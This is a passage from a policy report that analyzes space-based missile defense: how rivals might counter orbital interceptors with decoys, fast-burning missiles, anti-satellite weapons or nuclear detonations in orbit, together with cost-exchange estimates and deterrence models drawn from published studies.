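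A flatter trajectory also keeps a missile in the atmosphere for longer and shortens the flight, but the missile loses range and its body has to withstand more heat and stress. Stein and colleagues think flatter trajectories suit submarines best, since submarines can sail closer to their targets and so have range to spare.

Dimming a missile's exhaust, one of the ideas on the Soviet list, would probably achieve little, because in the 1980s American warning satellites could already detect aircraft afterburners.

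### More targets from one missile

Soviet engineers also looked for ways to keep a single hit during the boost phase from stopping every warhead on a missile. Podvig found a detailed study of a "modular missile", never flown, that would have given the Voevoda eight second stages instead of one. Once the first stage dropped away, the defense would have had to hit eight burning rockets, so the missiles in the 34 silos at Dombarovsky would have become 272 targets. The study estimated that the change would not significantly reduce the payload, which seems optimistic for a design with so many extra engines.

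Russia has tested a less drastic version, in which each warhead has its own small engine, called an independent post-boost vehicle. The warheads can scatter as soon as the main engines stop, instead of being released one at a time from a shared bus. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2017) reported, citing a US government source, that Russia tried this on September 12, 2017, with a missile fired from Plesetsk in the northwest to a range in Kamchatka. Stein and colleagues call the missile a Topol-M, but the original report identifies it as a three-warhead version of the Yars, a newer missile developed from the Topol-M.

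Giving each warhead its own engine and guidance system adds weight, because several small sets weigh more than one large one, so the missile carries fewer or lighter warheads. A standard Yars probably carries four. The War Zone's *Russia To Get Yars-M Ballistic Missiles With Novel Warhead Delivery System* later reported that Russian factories were preparing to produce the design, and cited a Moscow research center's view that it would probably have a shorter range. The article also warned that the idea might be a dead end. The evidence for a Chinese equivalent is weaker still. Some analysts infer from China's naming conventions that its new DF-61 missile has separate warhead engines.

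If each warhead had its own engine, all of them could leave the missile at once, and a hit after burnout would stop only one. This would weaken a defense that relies on having extra time after the boost phase, as Stein and colleagues' constellation against Russia's Sarmat missile does. It would not protect a missile that an interceptor hits during boost.

### Drawing fire

A decoy that can fool a boost-phase defense has to burn like a real missile, which makes it far more expensive than a balloon but still much cheaper than an ICBM. Carter noted that such a decoy needs no warhead or precise guidance, does not have to be very reliable, and could stand above ground beside the real silos. Bethe and colleagues imagined an attack that began mostly with decoys and switched to armed missiles as the defense ran out of interceptors.

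No country has published the price of a decoy ICBM, but suppose one costs $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million assumed earlier for a real missile. At CBO's prices, the defender would have to spend $66 billion to counter each decoy, so the cost-exchange ratio would rise from 660 to 3,300.

The cheapest decoys would have only a first stage. The MX's first stage burned for about 55 seconds, so a decoy using a copy of that stage would still look like an ICBM to a defense that fired after 45 seconds. If the defense waited until 75 seconds, the decoy would have burned out and the defense could identify it. But waiting that long would roughly double the number of interceptors needed, as would adding one decoy for each real missile if the defense could not tell them apart.

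Stein and colleagues suggest that China could also deplete a constellation in peacetime by regularly launching research rockets that imitate the first stage of its DF-31 missile. This would work only against a highly automated defense, because human operators could choose to ignore a single launch. China would also run some risk of having a research flight mistaken for an attack.

### Timing the launch

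The simplest tactic is to launch every missile at once, before fresh satellites can move into place. Carter saw few military penalties in doing so. But a country that has just suffered a counterforce strike may have lost some of the communications it needs to coordinate a large salvo. Launching everything also uses up missiles the government might have wanted to keep in reserve.

A more elaborate tactic exploits the gap that a first salvo leaves in the constellation. Stein and colleagues describe a rival that launches from a silo field, then fires mobile missiles from farther along the satellites' path when the emptied part of the constellation passes overhead. They add that careful design, with satellites on many different tracks, can counter this tactic.

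How well this tactic works depends on the orbits. If the satellites go no farther north than Hami, they all travel almost due east as they pass it, and the hole stays together for a while. China's easternmost silo field is roughly 1,300 km from Hami, a distance the emptied satellites would cover in about three minutes. If the orbits extend far enough north to cover Russia, satellites cross China in two different directions and the hole soon splits up. These are this report's rough estimates. A defender that fitted the orbits closely to China's latitude so that it needed fewer satellites would make the tactic easier.

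### Missiles from submarines

A submarine-launched missile has a boost phase like any other, and an orbital constellation covers both the oceans and the land within its band of latitudes. Satellites are much better for intercepting these missiles than ships or aircraft, which would require the defender to know where the submarine was.

Submarines are difficult to defend against because they can launch a dense salvo from almost anywhere at sea. China's six missile submarines carry 12 missiles each, and Russia's carry 16 each. A constellation that could intercept missiles from the 110 silos at Hami would have plenty of interceptors for one submarine. CBO's constellation is sized to take two shots at each of ten missiles, so it would not have enough interceptors to do the same for the 12 missiles from a single Chinese submarine.

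The constellation also has to cover a wide enough band of latitudes. Russian submarines can fire from the Barents Sea, above 70 degrees north, and a constellation built to cover Russia's heavy missiles up to 55.4 degrees would miss those launches. By this report's arithmetic, extending the same average density of satellites to 75 degrees would take about 17 percent more satellites. If all the orbits had the same tilt, the density over a submarine at the equator would be only about 64 percent of the average.

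Missiles from a submarine close to the American coast can reach their targets in ten minutes or less, according to Bethe and colleagues. They need less speed for the shorter trip, so the defense would have to hit them earlier. A submarine cannot launch all its missiles at once, which helps the defense slightly. But submarines are the weapons most likely to survive a counterforce strike, so their missiles are the ones a shield meant to end deterrence would most need to stop.

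### Weapons that avoid the boost phase

Orbital interceptors cannot stop a weapon that stays low in the atmosphere or travels underwater. The American Physical Society lists several that could get around American missile defenses, including cruise missiles and uncrewed underwater vehicles. It also lists warheads that travel part of an orbit and glide vehicles, but both must be launched by a large rocket, which an orbital interceptor could try to hit.

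| Weapon | Could an orbital interceptor reach it during boost? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers and their cruise missiles | No | In service in Russia and China |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No | In service in Russia |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | No | Russia announced a long test flight in October 2025. Not known to be in service at the start of 2026 |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone | No | Russia announced a test under reactor power in October 2025. Not known to be in service at the start of 2026 |
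| Avangard glide vehicle | Yes | First units in service |
| Sarmat, flying over the South Pole | Yes | Second known successful test in May 2026 |
| Warheads placed briefly in orbit | Yes | China tested a glide vehicle this way in 2021. No known deployment |

Cruise missiles are probably the most practical of these options. In 1984 Bethe and colleagues expected sea-launched cruise missiles to become a major part of both superpowers' forces once space-based defenses were in prospect. The CIA (1987) thought a likely Soviet response would include more ICBMs and more aircraft to carry cruise missiles. It expected Moscow to mix several approaches to reduce the risk from any one of them failing.

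Bombers and cruise missiles also have weaknesses. Bombers sit at a few known bases, where a first strike could destroy them. Fighters and ground-based missiles can shoot down cruise missiles, and Golden Dome is supposed to include defenses against them. China's older bombers would struggle to reach the continental United States, so Russia is much better placed than China to get around an orbital shield today.

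Burevestnik's reactor is meant to give it almost unlimited range, so it could approach from a direction with few radars. Poseidon would cross the ocean and explode near a coastal city. Both are slow compared with a ballistic missile, but retaliation against a city does not have to be quick. If they work, a handful of either would preserve some deterrent. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the Russian government, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

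Russia's Avangard glide vehicle separates from its rocket and glides through the upper atmosphere, changing course as it goes. Russia says it flies at 27 times the speed of sound. The idea goes back to Albatros, a glide vehicle that Soviet engineers added to their countermeasures plan in 1987 and flew twice in 1990. Podvig also traces Avangard to a 2004 test, which Russia presented as part of its reply to American missile defense. Avangard is hard for midcourse interceptors to hit because it spends most of its flight too low for them, but gliding doesn't protect the rocket on the way up.

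Russia may also be able to attack over the South Pole, avoiding most American radars and ground-based interceptors. A target 10,000 km away by the direct route is about 30,000 km away in the opposite direction, and Putin says Sarmat has a range of more than 35,000 km, according to OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026). A warhead in a partial orbit could also approach from the south, circling low over the Earth and then braking to fall on its target before completing a lap. But an interceptor that destroyed the rocket over Russia would stop it whichever route it was taking. Stein and colleagues consider this a real benefit of boost-phase defense, and it may be the strongest reason to prefer orbital interceptors to ground-based ones.

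### What the defender can say in reply

SDI's supporters thought critics made countermeasures sound too easy. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* argued that they were harder to develop and less effective than their proponents suggested. This was true of some countermeasures. Soviet plans to spin missiles and coat them with heat-absorbing material might have helped against lasers, but neither measure protects a missile from an interceptor that collides with it at several kilometers per second.

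The best-known reply is to build several layers of defense. As the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* put it, "No single layer need be perfect." If three layers each stopped 87 percent of the warheads that reached them, and their failures were independent, together they would stop about 99.8 percent. The foundation also argued that a measure that defeats one layer may make the warheads easier for another layer to stop.

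Carter's paper describes a missile that burns out at 80 or 90 km, where the air is still too thick to release light decoys or aim warheads precisely. The missile needs another 10 to 15 seconds of careful maneuvering, between about 90 and 110 km, before it can do either. It has also given up some of the payload that could have gone to decoys. The attacker can put one or two warheads on each of several small buses, so that the defense has several targets during those seconds instead of one. This solves much of the problem but adds weight.

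Layered defense helps less if the first layer fails badly. If fast-burning missiles defeated the boost-phase layer entirely, the other two would each have to stop about 95 percent of the warheads reaching them to achieve the same total, and the midcourse layer would face warheads hidden among decoys. The layers would also share sensors and communications, so their failures would not be fully independent.

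Carter added that technical experts disagreed less about the calculations than about how to interpret them. Countermeasures require money and time, limit the attacks a rival can plan, and reduce its confidence in the result. A government might hesitate to stake its survival on a tactic it had never tried against a real defense. Some analysts welcomed the likely Soviet reply because it would push Moscow from large missiles with many warheads toward small ones with a single warhead. But this argument concerns the kind of arms race that would follow, and it doesn't suggest that the Soviet Union would have lost its ability to launch a second strike.

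The defender's best argument is that a rival would need years to field new missiles. Russia began developing Sarmat in 2011, and by OPB's account the missile had only one known successful test before May 2026, along with a reported explosion in 2024. Topol-M was faster, growing out of a project that the Soviet government assigned in 1989. Russia deployed the first two missiles in 1997, even though the Soviet Union had collapsed in between. A new fast-burning missile would therefore probably take at least eight years to field, even in small numbers, and replacing a whole force takes years more.

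Some other responses would take much less time. Russia could load its stored warheads onto existing missiles, and Sarmat can probably carry up to ten, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. Decoy boosters are simpler than ICBMs, and changing a launch plan requires no new hardware. The rival would also have warning, because launching a constellation would take years and be visible to everyone. A defender that completed the constellation in less than about eight years would mostly face missiles that burn for three minutes or more. That defender would still need enough interceptors for a full salvo and a separate defense against cruise missiles.

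## Could a rival destroy or blind the constellation?

A rival that has no time to rebuild its missiles could attack the satellites instead. Interceptors orbiting at 300 to 500 km pass over the rival's territory on paths its radars can track and predict. Wright (2018), in *How to Think about Space-Based Missile Defense*, points out that a missile with a range of only 1,200 km, fired straight up, could carry a weapon high enough to hit them. China's DF-21D could do this, and so could North Korea's Nodong or Iran's Shahab 3 if those countries had a suitable weapon for them to carry.

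### What countries have tested

The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested weapons against satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from these tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. In wars, countries have so far used only methods that leave satellites intact, such as jamming.

Russia's main ground-launched anti-satellite weapon is Nudol, a missile fired from a truck. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia’s counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* describes about ten tests with mixed results, including a hit on a dead Soviet satellite in November 2021. It puts Nudol's reach at 850 km and describes it as probably operational. China has a similar weapon based on a mobile ballistic missile, according to *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight the First Space War*,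 and may have a newer one.

The 2021 test left 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. If a rival destroyed 20 interceptors and each left as much, they would leave 30,000 pieces, more than four times the total from all past tests. Air drag would eventually clear most of the debris, but until then it would threaten the surviving interceptors and everyone else's satellites.

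A second kind of weapon goes into orbit and approaches its target there. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) describes a Soviet one, in service from 1978 to 1993, that homed in by radar and blew itself up near the target. In July 2020 a Russian satellite released an object at 140 to 186 meters per second, which The Space Review describes as a likely weapons test. These weapons suit an attack on a few valuable satellites but make less sense against thousands of interceptors, because the attacker also has to pay to put its weapons in orbit.

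Lasers can dazzle a satellite's sensors without destroying it. Russia said in 2019 that at least five of its mobile missile divisions had a truck-mounted laser called Peresvet, which is meant to hide them from spy satellites. Stein and colleagues think that Peresvet and its Chinese equivalent could also damage the sensors of interceptors or warning satellites. According to The Space Review, Russia plans a laser with a range of 40,000 km to attack the warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Blinding a few of these satellites could weaken the defense more than destroying many interceptors, unless each interceptor carried its own sensors for detecting launches, as Brilliant Pebbles would have.

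Jamming or hacking the links between sensors and interceptors would have a similar effect. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war up to March 2025. A successful attack on Golden Dome's network could disable many interceptors at once.

### The 40 to 1 estimate

The best-known estimate of what it would cost to shoot down interceptors came from Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that invented Brilliant Pebbles. Speed (1990), in *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles*, found a cost advantage of at least 40 to 1 for small ground-launched weapons over undefended Pebbles in a general war. ("ASAT" is short for anti-satellite weapon.)

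Part of the advantage is that the weapon doesn't have to reach orbital speed. Climbing to 500 km takes a rocket capable of about 3.5 km/s, while putting a satellite into orbit there takes about 9.7 km/s. For the same payload, the rocket that only climbs can weigh a seventh as much.

The rest comes from the absentee problem. Speed's ratio is

*S* / (*b* × *A*)

where *S* is the cost of a satellite in orbit, *A* is the cost of the weapon, and *b* is the share of interceptors within reach of the missiles. He used $2 million, $0.5 million and 10 percent. The attacker has to destroy only the tenth of the constellation that could interfere, so each $0.5 million weapon cancels $20 million of satellites.

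He assumed that every shot hits and that the satellites have no defenses. His 10 percent also includes interceptors that would arrive after the boost phase, while the missile was releasing its warheads. If only boost-phase hits count, the share of interceptors within reach falls to 1 or 2 percent and the ratio rises to between 200 and 400 to 1. In a war of attrition, where the rival shoots down satellites over months and the United States replaces them, the absentee problem no longer helps the attacker and the ratio is only 4 to 1.

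The price of the weapon is the weakest part of the estimate. Speed budgeted $50,000 for the rocket, $100,000 for its guidance and $100,000 for the homing warhead, then doubled the total to $500,000 to be safe. Stein and colleagues think the weapons Russia and China have tested probably cost much more. Neither country publishes a price, but the comparable American SM-3 Block IIA costs nearly $30 million.

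The table repeats Speed's calculation for CBO's constellation, in which about 20 of the 7,800 interceptors are within reach of any one missile field. The weapon costs either $1.25 million, which is Speed's price in today's money, or $30 million. The rows below the first are this report's calculations and keep Speed's assumption that every shot hits.

| Anti-satellite weapon | Interceptor satellite | Attacker's advantage, opening a gap over one field | Attacker's advantage, war of attrition |
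|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million (Speed, 1990) | $2 million | 40 | 4 |
| $1.25 million | $22 million | 6,900 | 18 |
| $1.25 million | $2.55 million | 800 | 2 |
| $30 million | $22 million | 290 | 0.7 |
| $30 million | $2.55 million | 33 | 0.09 |

Even with expensive weapons, an attacker can open a gap in the constellation for far less than the constellation cost. In a war of attrition, however, if each weapon costs $30 million and each satellite $2.55 million, the defender can replace its losses for less than a tenth of what the attacker spends.

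These ratios somewhat overstate the rival's advantage, because it could build more missiles instead. CBO's design takes two shots at each missile, so the rival must destroy two interceptors to let one more missile through. At $30 million per weapon, this costs $60 million, compared with about $100 million for another missile. Against a shield that takes four shots, it costs $120 million. At that price per weapon, anti-satellite weapons therefore offer no large savings to a country that can build missiles, but at Speed's price they would.

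The true price is probably in between. Production methods that brought interceptors down to $1.3 million would presumably make anti-satellite weapons cheaper too, since both need a homing vehicle and an anti-satellite weapon needs a much smaller rocket.

### A gap for one salvo

If a rival destroyed a few interceptors, others in the same orbit would soon arrive to close the gap in coverage. In a constellation that Wright sketched to cover North Korea, each orbit holds 40 to 50 interceptors, and each interceptor covers the country for about 3.5 minutes. With 45 in an orbit, they pass two minutes apart. By this report's arithmetic, which ignores neighboring orbits, destroying one interceptor would open a gap of about 30 seconds, and destroying three in a row would open one of about four and a half minutes.

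Gaps close faster in a denser constellation. If CBO's interceptors can travel 650 km in time to hit a missile, about nine new ones come within reach of a missile field every minute. A rival that had destroyed the first 20 would have to destroy about 90 more to keep the gap open for ten minutes.

The gap also moves away from the launch site. If all the satellites orbit at the same height, the survivors return to the same arrangement after about 90 minutes, but by then the Earth's rotation has carried a missile field in northern China about 1,900 km east. Because the satellites follow different orbits, Stein and colleagues expect losses to thin the coverage more often than they open large holes in it.

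A rival that launches all its missiles together needs only a brief gap in the constellation. But it has to hit the interceptors before they can fire, and Speed estimates that they may still be 2,000 km away at that point. The rival must either base its anti-satellite weapons along the satellites' approach path or have them fly out to meet the satellites. Flying out 1,000 km roughly doubles the size of the rocket each weapon needs.

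In Speed's scenario, the Soviet Union also started the war at a moment of its choosing. A country trying to retaliate after a counterforce strike would have to coordinate dozens of anti-satellite launches with its missile launches, and ground-based weapons could open a gap for its submarines only if the submarines were fairly close to home. Opening a gap in the constellation therefore works better for a country that strikes first than for one that retaliates.

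### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear weapon detonated in space could disable the constellation without hitting each satellite. Its radioactive debris releases electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps in a belt. Satellites that repeatedly pass through the belt absorb radiation until their electronics fail.

In a study published in November 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton modeled a one-megaton nuclear explosion about 480 km above the South Atlantic. They found that it could disable about 98 percent of the modeled satellites within a week, Cole reports in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* Replacements could face radiation and debris for years.

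Damage that takes a week would come too late to help missiles that must launch at once. The immediate damage depends on shielding. Speed calculated that a 200-kiloton weapon would destroy well-shielded Pebbles only within 11 km. CBO's interceptors would orbit about 250 km apart on average, so one such bomb would destroy at most one. Stein and colleagues, however, expect damage to any satellite in the explosion's line of sight.

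But a rival whose submarines survived a first strike could delay its retaliation. It could set off a bomb in orbit, wait a week, and launch its remaining missiles through what was left of the constellation. This would take one successful explosion instead of dozens of precisely timed hits, so it may be the most serious threat to a finished constellation. It would also wreck the rival's own satellites, but a government that had already suffered a nuclear attack might not care. The result is uncertain because interceptors with good shielding might outlast the satellites in the model.

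Russia may be working on a nuclear space weapon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency says it is developing a satellite to carry one (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). In November 2026, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. The services believe it is an operational version of Kosmos-2553, which Russia launched in 2022, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports "part of a propaganda campaign", and German officials would not confirm them (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which Russia has joined, bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

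Pavel Podvig, the historian of the Soviet response to SDI, told Cole that the evidence was "extremely thin". He added that a bomb used in orbit is better not kept there beforehand. A rocket could carry it up when needed, although interceptors might then destroy the rocket. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it wanted "special assets" for attacking satellites. Stein and colleagues suspect that it might choose a ground-launched nuclear weapon because such a weapon would not have to hit its target directly.

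Stein argues that Golden Dome gives Russia a stronger reason to pursue nuclear weapons in orbit, because Russia cannot easily shoot down thousands of satellites one at a time. The number of interceptors protects the constellation against conventional weapons but not against a nuclear weapon in orbit.

### How the satellites could protect themselves

The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles* (1990) argued that the interceptors' large numbers would protect them. Numbers do protect the constellation as a whole, but a rival could still open a gap over one missile field.

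Interceptors could try to shoot down the weapons coming at them. But the attacking warheads are small and cold, which makes them hard to detect, and every interceptor fired at one is no longer available to stop a missile. Speed calculated that if both sides' weapons worked 90 percent of the time, a satellite attacked by ten weapons would have a 39 percent chance of surviving. No country has publicly shown that a satellite can defend itself this way. France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in "bodyguard" satellites, according to Samson and Brett, but those programs are at an early stage.

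Decoy satellites look more promising than they did in 1990. Speed considered satellites that release decoys when they detect an attack. If both sides spent equally, each Pebble would need about 185 one-kilogram decoys for half the threatened Pebbles to survive. Launching the decoys for 10,000 Pebbles would cost over $27 billion. By this report's arithmetic, if launch cost $500 per kilogram and Speed's other figures stayed the same, each Pebble would need about 80 decoys and launching them all would cost about $0.4 billion, not counting the cost of making them.

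But the attacker can counter this cheaply by firing a dummy rocket in peacetime, which forces the satellite to release its decoys, and then watching until air drag separates the light decoys from the heavy satellite. Countries have released decoys from missiles, but there is no public record of satellites using them to survive an attack.

Satellites can also move out of the way, as they already do to avoid debris, but the weapon can change course to follow them. Speed's homing vehicle could shift its course by 120 km in 100 seconds using propellant equal to half its weight, or about 7.5 kg. Giving a 2.5-tonne interceptor the same change in speed would take nearly 1.4 tonnes of extra propellant, by this report's calculation. Shielding is useful against radiation and perhaps lasers, but not against a collision.

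Spares and fast replacement would help most in a long conflict. Even a rocket ready on the pad could not fill a gap before a salvo had passed through it. Surviving satellites with enough fuel could spread out to repair a gap, but this would thin coverage elsewhere. One Starship could carry about 40 replacements. SpaceX has replaced Starlink satellites in large numbers, though not while under attack.

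### Keeping others out of orbit

A satellite that can hit a missile can probably also hit another satellite, or a rocket carrying one. Reuters' sources described the weapon China tested in October as a "system of many targets", according to The Straits Times. The first country to deploy a constellation might use it to stop its rivals from building their own.

Blocking space launches would take far fewer interceptors than a missile shield. If a rocket takes eight minutes to reach orbit and the defense fires a 4 km/s interceptor 45 seconds after launch, the interceptor could travel about 1,660 km before the rocket reaches orbit. On these assumptions, which are this report's own, about 70 interceptors could keep one within reach of every launch site on Earth, while covering one solid-fuel ICBM would take thousands. Satellites also tend to be launched one rocket at a time, so the blockading country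 would not have to stop a salvo.

A blockade that thin would be easy to break. Even at $30 million per weapon, the rival could destroy 70 satellites for about $2 billion, and the weapons would not have to reach orbit. Soviet scientists proposed making such weapons burn out very quickly to give interceptors little time to stop them. Samson told Reuters that China had "a long ways to go" before it was "holding the whole planet hostage from getting off Earth".

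The rival could impose its own blockade first. Speed thought the most "logical" Soviet strategy might be to shoot down each Pebble as soon as it reached orbit, before there were enough of them to matter. Either kind of blockade would mean attacking another nuclear power's spacecraft in peacetime. A half-built constellation would not protect its owner from retaliation, so a government could enforce a blockade only if it was willing to risk war.

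## Could a partial shield still weaken deterrence?

A country willing to attack first could destroy most of its rival's weapons on the ground and use a missile shield against the rest. That shield could be much smaller than one meant to stop the rival's whole arsenal, which is largely why nuclear powers worry about even modest defenses.

### A strike first, then the shield

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China, each on its own missile. A counterforce strike that destroys 80 percent of them leaves 120. If the shield stops 75 percent of those, 30 arrive. Without the strike, the same shield would let 150 through. The table, calculated for this report, gives the average number that would arrive at other strike and shield success rates.

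| Share destroyed by the strike | No shield | Shield stops 75% | Shield stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 150 | 30 |
| 80% | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| 90% | 60 | 15 | 3 |
| 95% | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The two effects multiply, so neither has to be nearly perfect. A shield alone would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each warhead to have an even chance of stopping all 600. If a strike had already destroyed 97 percent of them, the shield would need about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one that remained.

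The strike also reduces the number of interceptors the shield needs. If each interceptor hits half the time, a shield could stop 75 percent of missiles by firing two at each. CBO's design needs 780 interceptors in orbit for every missile it engages twice, so it would need about 94,000 to handle 120 missiles launched together from one field. But the missiles that survived the strike would mostly be scattered. If they launched from points spread evenly over an area of 2,000 by 1,000 km, about 17,000 interceptors would be enough by this report's rough estimate, a little over twice the number in CBO's constellation. The rival would be even easier to stop if damaged communications kept it from firing all its missiles at once.

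Real shields run out of interceptors, which gives striking first another advantage that a fixed interception percentage doesn't capture. Suppose a shield can stop at most 90 warheads. It would still cut the 120 survivors to 30, but if the rival fired all 600 before the strike, 510 would arrive. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press drew the same conclusion in 2006 about the limited defense the United States was then building. Notre Dame Magazine's *The world is no longer MAD* summarizes their argument that this defense made most sense as an adjunct to a first strike.

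### Weapons the strike cannot find

All of this depends on finding the rival's weapons. Suppose that 400 of the 600 warheads are in silos, 120 are on trucks and 80 are on submarines. Assume for illustration that a strike destroys 95 percent of the silo missiles if they are still there when it lands, and 90 percent of the trucks or submarines if the attacker can track them, or 25 percent if it cannot.

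| | Warheads surviving | Arriving through a 75% shield |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tracks both trucks and submarines | 40 | 10 |
| Trucks hide | 118 | 30 |
| Trucks and submarines hide | 170 | 43 |
| Both hide, and the silo missiles launch first | 550 | 138 |

The most detailed public study of this problem for China is by Glaser and Fetter (2016). When they wrote, China could reach American cities with about 20 ICBMs in silos and 25 on trucks. They estimated that if the United States knew where the silos were and attacked them, there was at least a 90 percent chance that no more than one of the missiles inside would survive.

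Mobile launchers are much harder to destroy. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties against some 30 Iraqi mobile launchers without a confirmed kill. China's launchers are larger and come with conspicuous support vehicles, and a nuclear weapon doesn't have to hit them precisely, but the United States would still have to find them. Glaser and Fetter estimated that a constellation of radar satellites able to do this would cost at least $100 billion, and that China could make it less effective with tunnels, decoys and jamming. Cheap imaging satellites worried them more, although these work only in daylight and clear weather.

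At that time, China's submarines were a poor place to hide missiles. They were about as noisy as Soviet submarines of the 1970s and needed almost two weeks to sail within range of the continental United States. Glaser and Fetter suggested that a longer-range missile could fix this by letting the submarines fire from protected waters near China.

One worked case starts with all 25 of China's mobile missiles surviving. One in five fails, so 20 launch. The United States fires two ground-based interceptors at each missile, each with a 30 percent chance of hitting, and about ten warheads arrive. If China used decoys and attacked the tracking radars, most of the 20 would get through.

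Glaser and Fetter expected China to have about 100 mobile ICBMs by 2030, but it already had 132 launchers by January 2026. Repeating their calculation with one warhead per launcher, China would launch about 106 missiles. The 44 American interceptors could engage 22 of them and stop about 11, so roughly 95 would arrive. This assumes that China had armed and dispersed every launcher before the American strike. It normally stores most of its warheads separately, so a surprise attack could destroy far more of them. Glaser and Fetter consider such an attack implausible, but they cite a RAND estimate that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American strike in 2017 if China had been on low alert, and 41 to 72 if it had been on high alert.

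### Is hiding getting harder?

Lieber and Press think the advantage is moving to the attacker. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argue that countries have protected their weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, and that accurate missiles and better remote sensing have made both less effective. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the argument in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press in *International Security*.

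Green and Long replied to Glaser and Fetter that in a long arms race, damage limitation is "far more technically plausible" than they had concluded. Green and Long had earlier found that the United States invested heavily in tracking Soviet mobile missiles by their radio signals, with some success. Glaser and Fetter accept that history and concede that the Soviet Union failed to operate its forces in the ways needed to protect them. But they argue that China could send shorter transmissions or use land lines, and that the outcome depends mostly on whether it bothers to do so.

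The growth of China's force since 2016 favors Glaser and Fetter's argument, because the United States now has far more launchers to find. But it doesn't settle the debate, because the best evidence on whether American intelligence can track Chinese missile trucks is secret, and a method that finds one truck may find most of them.

### Crises without a first strike

A shield could weaken deterrence even if nobody planned to use it with a first strike. In a crisis, both governments run some risk that events will get out of control and end in nuclear war, and the one less willing to run that risk backs down. Donald Rumsfeld, the U.S. defense secretary in 2001, feared that undefended countries would give in to "nuclear blackmail" by small states.

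Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, modeled such a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state. He defines a government's resolve as the highest risk of nuclear attack it would run in order to prevail. With a shield, it is effectively

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*)

where *w* is the value of winning, *s* is the cost of backing down, *d* is the cost of suffering a nuclear attack, and *e* is the shield's effectiveness, from 0 to 1.

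This report's example assumes payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for backing down, and −100 for an undefended attack. The last column shows the risk of attack multiplied by the chance that the attack gets through.

| Shield effectiveness | Highest risk of attack the government would accept | Resulting risk that an attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
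| 90% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 33% | 1.7% |

A government that pushed a crisis to its limit would give up nearly all of the shield's protection by taking bigger risks, though in practice it might stop well short of that limit. In Powell's full model, which includes the other state's choices and each side's uncertainty about the other's resolve, the chance that a nuclear weapon strikes the United States rises as the shield improves, and starts to fall only when the shield is very effective. The danger comes from correctly judging that the shield makes it safer to press harder, since nobody in the model overestimates the shield.

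The United States still does better on Powell's measure because it wins more often. But moderately good shields barely change either side's behavior. Even against a good shield, a small nuclear state could probably deter the United States from trying to overthrow its government, because it would take greater risks to survive than the United States would to remove it. Glaser and Fetter think China similarly cares more about Taiwan than the United States does.

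### How many warheads are enough?

In the early 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American planners calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. According to Glaser and Fetter, the threshold was set there mostly because more warheads would have added little damage, and not because of evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. By later estimates that included the effects of fire, 70 such warheads could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill the same share of Americans.

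McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought much less damage would deter real leaders. He wrote in 1969 that a decision that led to the loss of one city to a hydrogen bomb would be a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". By that standard, the 30 warheads in the first example would deter almost anything.

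Glaser and Fetter agree, but they point out that deterrence and damage limitation involve different choices. A leader deciding whether to start a confrontation compares the possible loss of cities with staying out of it. A leader who already believes a full nuclear attack is coming compares a large loss with a smaller one. In a 1960s memo, an American defense secretary claimed that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if a first strike and missile defenses could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter doubt this because they can't think of anything a president would do if 10 to 40 million Americans would die, but wouldn't do if 120 million would. The smaller number of deaths would still be much better for the country if war came.

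A partial shield matters most once war seems unavoidable. In peacetime, no sane government would attack if it expected 30 warheads to get through in retaliation. In a severe crisis, however, it might strike first if it expected 150 or 500 to arrive should it wait.

A government considering a first strike would also have to trust weapons that had never worked together in war. If the strike destroyed 70 percent of the warheads instead of 80, and the shield stopped 50 percent of the rest instead of 75, then 90 warheads would arrive instead of 30. If the shield's network failed completely, all 180 surviving warheads would arrive. The government could not rehearse such an attack, and it would get only one try. Some analysts conclude that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid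 Technological Change*, published by NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry.

The rival's planners cannot be sure that the shield will fail, so they have to plan for the possibility that it works, even if it is too unreliable for its owner to use.

### How Russia and China have responded

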